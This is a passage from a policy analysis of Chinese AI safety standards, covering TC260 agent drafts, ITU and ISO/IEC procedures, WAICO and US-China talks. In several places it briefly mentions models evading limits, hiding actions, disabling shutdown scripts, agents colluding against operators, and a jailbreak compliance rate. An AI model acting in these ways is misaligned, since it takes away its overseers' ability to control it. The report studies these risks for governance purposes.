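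The same article says the standard focuses on agent products and services for the public. That focus would leave out agents that a developer uses only internally, for example to write code or run experiments. Some of the most serious incidents in TC260's own list began in test environments, before the public was involved, so a standard for consumer products would not have prevented them.

The listed provisions also do not deal with weapons. The model in the earlier example, which helps novices work towards a biological weapon, could still ask for permission before every action, keep perfect logs and stop when told to. The standard would not cover the model if it only answered questions and used no tools.

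Some participants objected in the spring that the definition of an agent was unclear, that the technology was immature, and that binding rules might come too early and hinder innovation. The May policy defined agents as systems that can perceive, remember, decide, interact and act autonomously. That helps, but people could still dispute whether an assistant that asks for approval at every step acts "autonomously". The concern about timing is also reasonable, since a mandatory standard is slower to change than a practice guide.

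### The agent report and the documents around it

TC260's secretariat released a 90-page technical report on agents on 31 March 2026. Such reports have no legal force. TC260 describes its report on industrial robots and other embodied AI (2026), from the same series, as a forward-looking reference for writing national standards.

The agent report identifies 11 threats to an agent's perception, planning, memory and actions, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). Most are near-term problems such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread between systems. Two of the countermeasures, limits on an agent's autonomy and mechanisms for intervening in a system, suggest some concern about loss of control.

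The report proposes eight new standards, six of them for the next one to two years. The first is a basic security framework for agents. Others cover agent testing, secure connections between agents, collaboration among several agents, and the grading of agent applications. The testing standard, which is still only a proposal, matters most for frontier risk because it could specify how to check for deception or resistance to shutdown.

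Work on connections between agents has gone furthest. In June 2026 the SAC and its parent agency published eight documents, GB/Z 185-2026, whose prefix marks them as guidance rather than binding standards. China Electronics Standardization Institute wrote them with more than 30 organisations, including Huawei and Tsinghua University. According to 马 (2026), in *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布*, they cover how agents identify themselves, find one another and call tools. Cao (2026), in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*, describes the aim as cutting costs and improving security so that more businesses adopt agents. Commercial demand is probably the main reason the drafters finished these documents first.

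TC260 has also been writing security guides for agents. On 1 July it issued one for organisations that deploy or use agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines for deployment* (2026). The draft it released on 29 July covers identity checks, access control and secure communication between agents, according to MLex's *China seeks views on AI agent interaction security standard* (2026). These measures should make it harder for an outsider to impersonate or hijack an agent. They would do less to stop two properly identified agents from cooperating to break their operators' rules.

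TC260's data security group has proposed a further standard on how agents handle data. It would require checks each time an agent retrieves information, calls a tool or writes to its long-term memory. In critical infrastructure and other high-impact settings, two people would have to verify some operations where necessary. SESEC presents the proposal mainly as data protection, but two-person verification would also limit what a malfunctioning agent could do.

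### The draft on grading AI applications

On 15 July 2026, TC260 published a draft recommended standard for developers and operators to classify and grade AI applications. It turns the five levels in the governance framework into a method that companies can apply themselves.

The company first classifies an application by its setting, its level of intelligence and its task, which can range from generating content to supporting decisions to controlling something autonomously. It then estimates how likely each risk is and how severe the harm would be. The strictest applicable level determines the overall grade, so several small risks can't offset an extremely serious one.

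An appendix to the draft lists risks to computer systems, information, the physical world, people's thinking and ethics. China Briefing's *China’s Draft AI Security Classification and Grading Standard* (2026) compares this list with version 2.0 of TC260's framework, which covered loss of control. It identifies no clause in the draft on loss of control or weapons.

China Briefing gives the deadline for comments as 13 September 2027 and takes this as a sign that TC260 expects a lot of input. The year is probably a misprint, because 13 September 2026 would give the public exactly 60 days, the usual minimum. If so, TC260 could already be revising the draft.

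A grade alone would not stop a company from releasing anything. It could matter under the May policy if regulators required filing, testing or the power to recall a product for agents above a certain level. The draft, like the framework's own grading, suits applications better than models, so a developer that publishes only a model's weights might have nothing to grade.

### The industry ministry's benchmark

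MIIT is building a safety benchmark separate from the one CAICT already runs. In July 2026 its National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre invited companies and experts to help, and gave them until the next day to apply. The benchmark will cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026). Automated tests will feed models unusual or hostile inputs, and people will oversee the results.

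The plan covers 31 risks in five categories, as do TC260's 2024 requirements for generative AI, so the ministry's centre may well be building tests for TC260's list. Such tests would help companies comply with GB/T 45654-2025, but they would have the same limits as the list. Chen mentions hallucinations, data leaks and jailbreaks, but no test for weapons, cyberattack or loss of control.

CAICT's own benchmark is more promising because version 2.0 has a section on frontier safety. However, the tests CAICT announced for the first half of the year covered only some of the benchmark's risks. Its first-quarter results covered agents on users' devices. Concordia AI reports that these agents rarely produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. A model that avoids harmful content can evidently still carry out harmful tasks, which supports TC260's decision to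 treat agents separately.

### Which promises could become clauses soonest

Most of the AIIA commitments already have a related standard or draft.

| AIIA promise | Nearest standard or draft | Prospect |
|---|---|---|
| Protect training data | GB/T 45652-2025, on data for pre-training and fine-tuning | Already in a recommended standard |
| Prepare for incidents | TC260's emergency response guide of September 2025 | Could become a national standard fairly easily |
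| Set up risk teams | Draft on assessing the maturity of AI security | Circulated for comment in spring 2026 |
| Assess risks from agents | Mandatory agent standard | Draft due at the end of 2027 |
| Set risk baselines | Draft on grading applications | Levels, but no limit on acceptable risk |
| Red-team models before release | CAICT's and MIIT's benchmarks | Tests exist or are planned, but no standard yet |
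| Take "appropriate" open-source measures | None of the drafts described here | Probably the last |

The commitments on data and incidents are the closest to becoming clauses in a standard, because cybersecurity specialists have written similar rules for years, but they are among the least relevant to frontier risk. TC260's emergency response guide sorts incidents into harmful content, data breaches and attacks on AI systems, defines four levels of severity, and sets out how companies should report serious cases to regulators. It mentions AI-driven cyberattacks only briefly and does not mention loss of control, according to AI Safety in China.

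The promise on agents is likely to be the first backed by a mandatory standard. Nine months after thirteen companies signed the AIIA's agent commitments, CAICT and 19 other organisations, including Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba and Ant Group, published another pledge on 4 November 2026. 联合早报's *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险* (2026) reports that the pledge calls for risk assessment, monitoring and automatic cut-offs to prevent agents from exceeding their permissions or behaving uncontrollably, and for users to keep final control over important matters.

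These promises closely match the provisions SESEC had described in April for the mandatory standard, so the companies may have been promising in November what they expected the state to require later. If so, standards influence pledges as well as the other way round, and the next voluntary pledge may show more about regulators' plans than about what companies would do by choice.

### Why agents moved ahead of capability thresholds

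AI agents caused visible trouble in China in 2026. Xinhua's *China accelerates AI agent governance amid emerging security risks* reports that the national vulnerability database recorded 111 flaws associated with OpenClaw between 14 and 28 April. Millions of people could understand the harm from a program that leaked their files. There has been no comparable public incident in China involving a model that might help someone make a pathogen, and ideally regulators will not wait for one.

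The state also wants companies to use agents widely. A bank or factory is more likely to buy an agent if it can check the agent's identity, restrict its permissions and see what it did, so safety rules covering these controls support the government's industrial policy. A capability threshold mainly gives a developer a reason to delay or withhold a model, and would be especially awkward for companies that release their weights.

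Agent security also suits the people who write TC260's standards, because they already have tests for permissions, logs and access control. A test for dangerous biological knowledge needs biologists, confidential questions and a decision about how much help is too much. China had formulated nearly 200 key AI standards by August 2026, according to Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026), so a general shortage of standards work is not the obstacle.

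Experts also disagree about the risk itself. Geopolitechs writes that many Chinese experts consider catastrophic accounts of agents overstated, because people can always limit an agent's computing power, spending and permissions or switch it off. This argument looked stronger in May than in September, when TC260 listed cases of models evading such limits. Limits still help, but those cases show that developers also have to test whether a capable model stays within them. Zhao Zhiguo, a former chief engineer at MIIT, had already described the risk from agents as extending from technical faults to a loss of control over decisions, in Economic Daily's *筑牢智能体发展安全防线* (2026). He wanted graded management of high-risk agents, with clear duties for their developers, deployers and operators.

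If someone proposed a mandatory capability threshold to WG9 in spring 2027 and it moved as fast as the agent standard, drafting would finish around the end of 2028. A practice guide could appear much sooner. CAICT already has its frontier safety tests, and its representative is a vice-chair of WG9. TC260 could start by requiring companies to report their results on those tests, then add a limit once it knew how current models performed.

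## The ITU and ISO/IEC routes

A Chinese national standard has direct legal effect only in China, so it can affect developers elsewhere only if its contents become part of a document that foreign regulators or customers use. The Global AI Governance Action Plan, which the World AI Conference released in Shanghai in July 2025, calls for faster work on AI safety standards at the ITU, ISO and IEC. It also proposes shared safety-testing platforms whose results different countries would accept. Concordia AI thought the plan strongly supported international safety measures but doubted its practical effect. The plan came from the conference rather than directly from the central government, and no ministry had publicly taken responsibility for it.

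Other countries can change or reject a Chinese text at both the ITU and ISO/IEC. How easily they can do so depends on the procedure, which differs between the two, and on the subject. Countries can agree much more easily on rules for how an agent identifies itself than on a limit on how much a model may help with a biological weapon.

### Starting a project at the ITU

Governments join the ITU as Member States. Companies can join its standards arm, ITU-T, as Sector Members or as Associates, who have fewer rights. Huawei and China Mobile are Sector Members. Study groups write ITU-T's standards, which are called Recommendations. Study Group 17 covers security, and Study Group 13 covers future networks, including their use of machine learning. Study Group 21 covers multimedia and took over AI work from Study Group 16, which Noah Luo of Huawei used to chair. Zhao Houlin, a Chinese official, headed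 the ITU from 2015 to 2022.

A member that wants a new Recommendation submits a justification to the relevant study group. ITU's *New normative work item A.1 justification template* has spaces for listing related work at other standards bodies and for naming the governments, companies and universities that commit to contributing actively to the work.

ITU members have argued for years about how long that list of supporters should be. A proposal to the ITU's WTSA-20 standards assembly called for at least two members to commit to the work, because an item could enter the work programme with no supporter except its author. A submission to the ITU's 2016 assembly had already objected that no fixed number of countries could guarantee a good standard. A more recent contribution also opposes stricter conditions, on the grounds that the meeting should decide by consensus and supporters are only part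 of the case for an item. The ITU was due to finish revising these working methods in 2026.

Loose entry rules make it fairly easy for a Chinese company to put a subject such as deception tests on the agenda, provided participants at the meeting don't object. But an item on the work programme shows only that somebody wants to write a standard. It is weak evidence that other countries want one, and even weaker evidence that they would use it.

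Chairing a study group may matter more than sponsoring an item. The WTSA-20 proposal also objected that chairs could refuse to allow discussion of almost any question, and that this had already happened. A chair with that power can block discussion of a subject more easily than get a text approved, because approval depends on the other members.

### Fast and slow approval

Most Recommendations go through the alternative approval process (AAP). Once a study group agrees that a draft is ready, the ITU publishes it for a four-week last call. If nobody makes a substantive comment, the Recommendation is final. Otherwise, the drafters try to resolve the comments, and the draft goes through a further review or back to the study group. According to the ITU, Member States and Sector Members can take part throughout, while Associates can comment only during the last call. The ITU's *About AAP* lists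 approval with substantial changes, failure, and transfer to a slower procedure among the possible outcomes.

The ITU reports that a standard took around four years to approve and publish until the mid-1990s, whereas approval under the fast procedure now takes two months on average and sometimes only five weeks. These figures exclude drafting, which can take much longer.

Under the ITU's rules, the slower procedure, called the traditional approval process, applies to Recommendations with policy or regulatory implications. The ITU first asks the Member States whether the study group may consider the draft for approval, and at least 70% of those that reply must agree. The study group can then approve the text only if no government at the meeting opposes it, so a single delegation can block it.

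A Chinese draft on agent identities or the format of activity logs would probably qualify for the fast route. A draft that required developers to withhold a model above a capability threshold would have obvious regulatory implications, so it would need the consent of every government present. AI Safety in China reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States would "totally reject" international bodies' efforts to assert centralised control over AI. He was not talking about technical standards, but a government that holds this view is unlikely to consent to such a requirement at the ITU. Beijing could just as easily object to a Western draft that restricted the release of open-weight models.

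The drafters could avoid some of this by writing a Recommendation that describes how to test whether an agent stops when told to, but lets each government set its own passing score. The members would still have to agree that the text was purely technical and that it belonged at a telecommunications agency.

### What a Recommendation can change

ITU Recommendations are voluntary until a government writes one into law, or a ministry or telecoms operator requires it in a tender.

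For this reason, developing countries matter more at the ITU than their share of the AI industry would suggest. A country without the specialists to write its own AI standard can adopt one from the ITU, a UN agency where it has the same formal standing as China or the United States. Its regulator and telecoms companies probably use other ITU documents already. If the ITU Recommendation it adopts matches a Chinese company's products, that company can sell there without adapting them.

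However, few of these countries have frontier model developers. Even if many adopted a Recommendation, it would first affect the products their governments and companies buy. DeepSeek or OpenAI might add an identity system to an agent to win those customers, but they would have much less reason to change how they test a new model before release.

### The ballots at ISO and IEC

The AI subcommittee, SC 42, and the security subcommittee, SC 27, both belong to JTC 1, the joint committee of ISO and IEC. JTC 1 relies on ballots, as the 2016 submission to the ITU pointed out when it warned against copying its requirements. Each country has one vote, which its national standards body casts. For China that is the SAC. Countries that undertake to vote and contribute regularly are participating members. The ISO/IEC Directives set out the main stages:

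| Stage | What happens | What the project needs to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Usually a national body proposes a standard | Approval by two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and experts from at least four or five of them |
| Working draft | The experts write a text | Agreement in the working group |
| Committee draft | National bodies comment | Consensus in the subcommittee |
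| Enquiry | National bodies vote on the full draft | Approval by two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Final draft | A last vote, if the committee needs one | The same majorities as at enquiry |

The limit on negative votes gives a fairly small group of countries a veto. If thirty participating members vote on a draft and nobody else does, eight votes against would defeat it because they exceed a quarter of the total, even though the other twenty-two votes would meet the two-thirds rule. European countries vote separately, through their own standards bodies, so eight votes against a Chinese draft might not be hard to find. A Western draft could fail in the same way if China found seven allies.

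China has taken part in SC 42 from the start. The subcommittee held its first meeting in Beijing in April 2018, although the American standards institute, ANSI, runs its secretariat. The standards China has led there include ISO/IEC 5392, published in January 2024, which gives a reference architecture for knowledge engineering (building systems that store and reason with expert knowledge). Its publication shows that a Chinese-led AI project can pass the ballots, but it is a poor guide to how a standard on frontier risk would fare, because describing the parts of such a system doesn't require any government to accept a limit on its companies.

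A national body can also use a fast track, submitting an existing standard directly to the enquiry vote. China could in principle do this with one of its recommended standards. This would save the time needed for the early stages, but foreign experts would see the text only after Chinese experts had settled it, and some countries might vote against the standard for that reason alone.

### Where a TC260 text would go

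China's counterpart to SC 27 is TC260, and its counterpart to SC 42 is TC28/SC42. SC 27 is best known for ISO/IEC 27001, which sets requirements for managing information security. SC 27 would be a natural place for TC260's work on agent identities, permissions and protection against data leaks.

Tests for deception or resistance to shutdown fit less well there, because they concern how a model behaves when nobody has attacked it. They would more naturally go to SC 42, where TC260's working group on AI would depend on a different Chinese committee, TC28/SC42, to represent its work. TC28/SC42 has its own drafts to promote and might not give priority to a rival committee's.

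The SAC votes in both subcommittees and oversees both Chinese committees, so it could settle the matter by sending a joint delegation. It might also have to divide the text. *Anquan* can cover both a hijacked agent and one that ignores its operator, but abroad these could become two projects, with different experts and timetables. The hijacking project would probably finish first because security specialists already know how to test for it.

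### What the existing standards require

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the AI standard for which companies can most easily seek certification. It requires a company to set criteria for acceptable risk, assess the risks of its AI systems, choose controls, and have management approve the remaining risk. The company must also consider how its systems could affect individuals and society. ISO/IEC 23894, from the same year, gives guidance on managing AI risk and builds on ISO 31000, the general risk management standard that the Shanghai framework's stages resemble. Neither document includes a test for dangerous capabilities or sets a level of risk at which a developer must stop.

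Under ISO/IEC 42001, the developer whose model helps novices towards a biological weapon should record the risk and decide what to do about it. If the company ignored its own procedure, an auditor could object, and it might lose its certificate. But if its managers followed the procedure and accepted a high risk, the company could release the model and remain certified. Customers can tell from the certificate that the company has a process for making such decisions, but not whether it makes them well.

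The standard could still be useful for frontier risk if a company applied it with demanding criteria. Z.ai, for instance, could adopt capability thresholds as its criteria for acceptable risk, and an auditor could then check whether it met them. This would give a voluntary framework some outside scrutiny without a new international standard. But the auditors would need access to the test results and enough expertise to understand them, and the company could still choose lenient thresholds.

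ISO/IEC TS 8200, a 2024 technical specification on the controllability of automated AI systems, is the most relevant document for loss of control. It covers how operators observe a system's state, how control passes from one party to another, and how to verify that both work. This would help a company design a reliable way for an engineer to take over from an agent. It would help less with a model that hides what it is doing or disables its own shutdown script, since the engineer may not know that anything is wrong. TC260's list of such cases could be a useful starting point for a revision.

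### How much influence China has

Critics of China's standards policy worry about more than formal votes. CEIAS, a research institute in Central Europe, argues that institutions also gain influence by training officials, coordinating research and building lasting networks. In *Интеллектуальное большинство* (2026), a column for the Russian newspaper Kommersant, Anna Sytnik describes a long-running Chinese policy of proposing new standards, starting technical committees and placing more Chinese experts in standards bodies. China also signs mutual recognition agreements and writes its national requirements into contracts and aid programmes abroad. Sytnik sits on an expert council that promotes Russia's role in the BRICS group of emerging economies, so she is not a habitual critic of Beijing.

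The contracts and aid programmes may be the most effective of these methods because they don't require a vote. A country that accepts a Chinese system together with its technical requirements has in practice adopted a Chinese standard, whatever the ITU decides.

China's numbers of proposals, experts and committee posts are often cited as evidence that it dominates international standards, but they measure effort better than influence. An ITU item may have little support beyond its sponsor, and at ISO and IEC even a draft with majority support fails if more than a quarter of the votes are against it. A published standard may still go unused. A foreign regulator referring to a Chinese-led standard, or a foreign company following one outside China, would be better evidence of influence.

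China does not yet have much to propose internationally on frontier risk, since neither TC260's documents nor the AIIA commitments set capability thresholds. It is more likely to succeed first with a standard on agent permissions, logs and identities, because it has already done a lot of work on them. Such a standard would be useful, but governments might wrongly treat it as sufficient for the most capable models.

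### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has also created its own international body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and that autumn Xi Jinping told the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit that it would promote cooperation on development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement establishing WAICO in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. More countries signed on 31 July, including Vietnam, Iran and Togo, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By 12 August, China counted 38 founding members.

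None of WAICO's signatories belongs to the G7 or the European Union. Sytnik also points out that only seven of the eleven BRICS members have signed; India, Egypt, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have not. WAICO therefore can't claim to represent developing countries as a whole, and it lacks several governments whose approval a worldwide standard would need.

The agreement limits WAICO to civilian AI, and Article 3 makes aligning members' technical standards one of its functions. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, suggests that WAICO could adopt legally binding principles or guidelines without a further treaty. Its council, in which each state has one vote, should decide by consensus. If that fails, a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting is enough, with a quorum of two-thirds of all members. WAICO has 38 members, so the quorum is 26, and if only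 26 attended and all voted, 18 could approve a text. Approval by fewer than half the members would be quick but would do little to persuade the others to apply the text.

WAICO has only two permanent organs, the council and a secretariat in Shanghai. Sytnik notes that the agreement does not provide for a standing, independent scientific body, although WAICO intends to help align technical standards. A test for biological or cyber capabilities needs specialists, so WAICO would have to create a subsidiary body, which the agreement allows, or use the work of an institution such as CAICT or the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The second option would be quicker and would make the test more dependent on Chinese work.

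Donations could have a similar effect. WAICO can accept contributions from companies and individuals as well as governments. The council must approve them, and they may not distort the organisation's aims, but the agreement does not limit the share that one donor can give or require a public register of donations. A large AI developer could in theory help pay for work on standards that its own products would have to meet.

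WAICO was still being set up in late 2026. Its founding agreement needs three ratifications to take effect. In November China became the first founding member to approve it, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). A Russian government decree accepting the agreement took effect on 26 November. The Russian business site Клерк.ру reported that the agreement itself took effect that day, but China and Russia account for only two of the three ratifications. Unless another country had also ratified, the site may have confused the agreement with the decree.

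At the members' first summit, in Beijing, Iran proposed a department for AI ethics, and one of its officials called for affordable access to computing power and models, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. He also urged members to take the military use of AI seriously, although the agreement excludes military use from WAICO's remit. China's offers to developing countries include 5,000 training places and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. For most members, these benefits are probably a stronger reason to join than a say in frontier safety.

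The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* argues that WAICO does not need formal authority to influence how the world uses AI. This is plausible for the products and standards that member countries choose, because officials trained on Chinese systems may well specify similar ones later. It is less plausible for the safety of frontier models. Most of these models come from the United States, which is not a member, and China, whose government can already regulate its developers.

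WAICO could have more effect on frontier standards by working through the ITU, ISO and IEC. Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes WAICO as independent of the UN system, but its members also belong to the ITU. They could agree on a position in Shanghai and then supply the supporters that a Chinese proposal needs in Geneva. This would help start a draft but would not overcome a single government's objection on the slow route. At ISO and IEC, members could help with votes only if their national standards bodies took an active part in the relevant subcommittee.

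### The WTO rule on mandatory standards

World trade law gives China a further reason to want its texts adopted internationally. Under Article 2.4 of the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, members should base their technical regulations, which include mandatory Chinese standards, on relevant international standards that exist or are nearly complete. A government may depart from an international standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for achieving a legitimate aim, such as national security or the protection of human health. A regulation that pursues such an aim and follows the international standard is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

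An early international standard therefore has an advantage over later national ones. If ISO and IEC published an agent standard based on TC260's work, China's mandatory standard would already match it, and other countries planning binding rules for similar products would be expected to base them on it. If ISO and IEC instead adopted a text based on Western practice, China would need a reason to require something different.

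The rule is weaker for AI than for toys or electrical plugs. The agreement covers goods, so it would apply most clearly to an agent built into a phone. A cloud agent sold by subscription looks more like a service, and the WTO's services agreement has no equivalent general duty to start from international standards. Downloadable model weights are hard to classify as either. Another government would also have to bring a complaint, and China could defend many of its AI rules on national security grounds.

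A WAICO text might not count as an international standard. In a 2012 dispute over "dolphin-safe" tuna labels, the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that an international standardising body must be open to the relevant bodies of all WTO members. It found that an organisation which countries could join only by invitation, after its existing members agreed by consensus, did not qualify. WAICO is formally open to all states, but its council must approve each application. If approval is a formality in practice, WAICO would have a better case than the tuna organisation did. The ITU, ISO and IEC have much longer records as standards bodies, so a Chinese text that went through one of them would be harder to challenge.

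China's mandatory agent standard will probably be finished too soon for the rule to constrain it much. Its drafters are due to finish in late 2027, while an ISO/IEC project commonly takes about three years. Other countries could use the standard's planned English version when they start writing their own binding rules.

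## Whether Chinese and Western standards will converge

Delegates at ISO and IEC would compare a Chinese draft on frontier risk with American and European work. An American committee has begun writing a standard on the same subject, and the European Union has a detailed code of practice backed by a law.

### The American project

The American project, INCITS 594, is named after the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards, a standards developer that ANSI accredits. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the standard as a framework for managing the "unique risks" of the most advanced general-purpose systems. It will cover every stage of risk management. ANSI gives cyberattack and biological threats as examples of these risks but does not list loss of control, although Rohit Israni, who chairs INCITS's AI committee, speaks of "increasingly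 autonomous and capable systems".

INCITS has opened the project to industry, government, academia and civil society. Its most prominent supporter is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. The forum's director, Chris Meserole, endorsed the standard and was due to lead a conference session on it in July 2026, with speakers from Microsoft, the US standards agency NIST and the University of California, Berkeley. The companies with the best-known frontier safety frameworks will therefore probably do much of the drafting. They know how the tests work, but they have little reason to write a standard that requires much more than they already do.

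When ANSI made its announcement in June, INCITS was still recruiting participants and nobody had set a publication year. So TC260 could still be the first to publish a method for testing dangerous capabilities if it started soon.

INCITS 594 has a fairly direct route to ISO and IEC. The committee that Israni chairs also prepares American positions for SC 42, the ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI. ANSI could propose the text there as a new project or submit the finished standard directly to the enquiry vote. The announcement mentions no plan to do either, and the text would face the same ballots as a Chinese proposal. But a finished standard backed by the leading American developers would be a strong starting point for SC 42, and China has nothing comparable on frontier risk.

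### The EU's code of practice

The EU published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. The chapter on safety and security names four systemic risks that a developer must always assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation.

A signatory writes a safety framework, defines measurable levels of risk, and decides in advance which levels are acceptable. It then tests its model and reports the results to the European Commission's AI Office. If it finds the risks unacceptable, it must not go ahead with the model. This is close to the Seoul stopping rule, except that the company is accountable to a regulator.

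Signing the code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act legally requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply, while other companies have to show it another way. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

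The list of signatories that the Commission published in August 2025 included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral, but no Chinese developers. Chinese developers may still have to comply with the Act, because it applies to anyone who places a model on the EU market. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic computer calculations). ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the largest Chinese training runs used roughly twice that many.

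A few Chinese developers probably already have legal duties under the EU AI Act. Releasing a model's weights for free would not exempt them, because the Act's open-source exceptions do not cover models with systemic risk. The rules would be harder to enforce against a company with no European office.

### The case for a shared text

Chinese and Western lists of frontier risks already look much alike. TC260's framework covers at least three of the European code's four risks. DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 covers all four, though it omits radiological and nuclear weapons, and it uses the European term "systemic risk". DeepSeek may well have written the policy with European rules in mind. If so, a foreign law has done more than any international committee to align a Chinese developer with Western practice.

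Brian Tse, who heads Concordia AI, told Reuters in an article carried by Channel NewsAsia that "Chinese and American experts largely agree on AI risks" but differ over how to frame and prioritise them. He is well placed to know, though his organisation exists partly to encourage this kind of agreement. The difference matters a great deal for a standard, because drafters have to decide which tests a company must run first and which failures should delay a release.

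The other main evidence for convergence is the official dialogue between the United States and China. An earlier attempt in Geneva in 2024 achieved little. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) describes the next two years as a freeze in direct contact on AI safety. The freeze ended in May 2026, when Trump visited China and the two presidents agreed to set up a new dialogue.

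The first round of the US-China AI dialogue took place in the United States in September as part of regular trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the round. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said they would resume by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

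Before the next summit, Bessent said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the closest the dialogue has come to the subject of standards. When Xi met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, he called for coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both governments had confirmed a second round for 27 November, but the September round is the latest known to have taken place.

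In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion piece for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, Abiri (2026) argues that the Chinese and US governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. For such talks, their technical experts would soon need a common vocabulary and probably some shared tests.

However, the talks could succeed without producing a standard. An incident channel deals with harm that has already begun, and two governments can run one without agreeing on a single test. Other agreements are weaker than they sound. Bessent announced after Shenzhen that both presidents wanted humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, but according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the meeting included this. VOA also quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. His officials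 could still share test methods under that policy, but would struggle to support an international text that specified when American companies must stop.

Some supporters of US-China talks on AI also want them to be limited. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends a modest exchange of technical practice, without negotiation, that would cover cyber threats, weapons misuse and unreliable systems but leave out export controls and open-source policy. These limits would make it easier to keep the talks going. But a standard for Chinese developers has to deal with open-weight release, so that question would have to be settled elsewhere.

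### The case for rival texts

Chinese state media were suspicious when the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI called for slower development of frontier AI in September 2026. China Daily described the calls as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance and compared the companies to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list. Global Times said the real aim was to hold China back through technological barriers and "regulatory monopolies".

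These editorials are propaganda, but the suspicion has some basis. On 14 May, during Trump's visit, Anthropic published a report that called advanced chips essential for training frontier models. According to Fudan University, the report warned that Chinese laboratories could use loopholes in export controls to come within a few months of American ones. A Chinese delegate who has read it might reasonably wonder whether a capability threshold drafted with Anthropic's help would be a safety measure or another way to protect the American lead.

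Zhipu's experience would not have reassured Chinese companies. Eight months after Zhipu accepted the Seoul commitments, the US Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, which restricts its access to American technology. The department cited Zhipu's alleged role in China's military modernisation, not how it tests its models, but signing the commitments had not led the US government to regard it as a partner. China was also not a founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes, where governments compare their methods for testing models.

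The American government has its own evidence for distrust. In September 2025 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. Bessent has since called Chinese models "dangerous" and said that the best defence against their use in cyberattacks was to keep American laboratories ahead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the American government restricted China's remote access to advanced chips in overseas data centres.

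McGuire concludes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety, and that only a narrow dialogue combined with maximum pressure through export controls can change its position. But such pressure also supports the Chinese claim that safety is a pretext. Kimmel writes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that earlier talks turned into exchanges of grievances. More export controls would add to those grievances.

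China and the United States have clashed openly over a technical standard before. In 2003 China announced that wireless devices sold there would have to use its own security standard, WAPI. The United States objected, and China suspended the requirement the next year. In 2006 the members of ISO and IEC chose a rival standard from IEEE, an engineering association based in the United States. China later allowed phones with ordinary Wi-Fi if they also supported WAPI, so manufacturers built both into the same phone.

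The comparison has limits. China had a finished standard to defend in 2003, but it now has no official text with capability thresholds to set against INCITS 594. Chinese and American experts also still sit on the same ISO and IEC subcommittees despite the rivalry over chips. Even the China Daily editorial complained mainly about exclusion, arguing that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global". A country that wanted to write its own rules in isolation would have less reason to object to being excluded.

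Beijing has changed its mind about AI talks before. A former Biden administration official recalls in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that China at first gave American proposals to discuss AI "a cold shoulder". It agreed later, after concluding that other countries expected leadership from the two powers and that it had little to lose by talking. China also has little to lose by taking part in a standards committee. Accepting a limit on Chinese developers would be a much bigger concession, so China might join the work and still vote against the resulting standard.

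### The case for separate texts with shared tests

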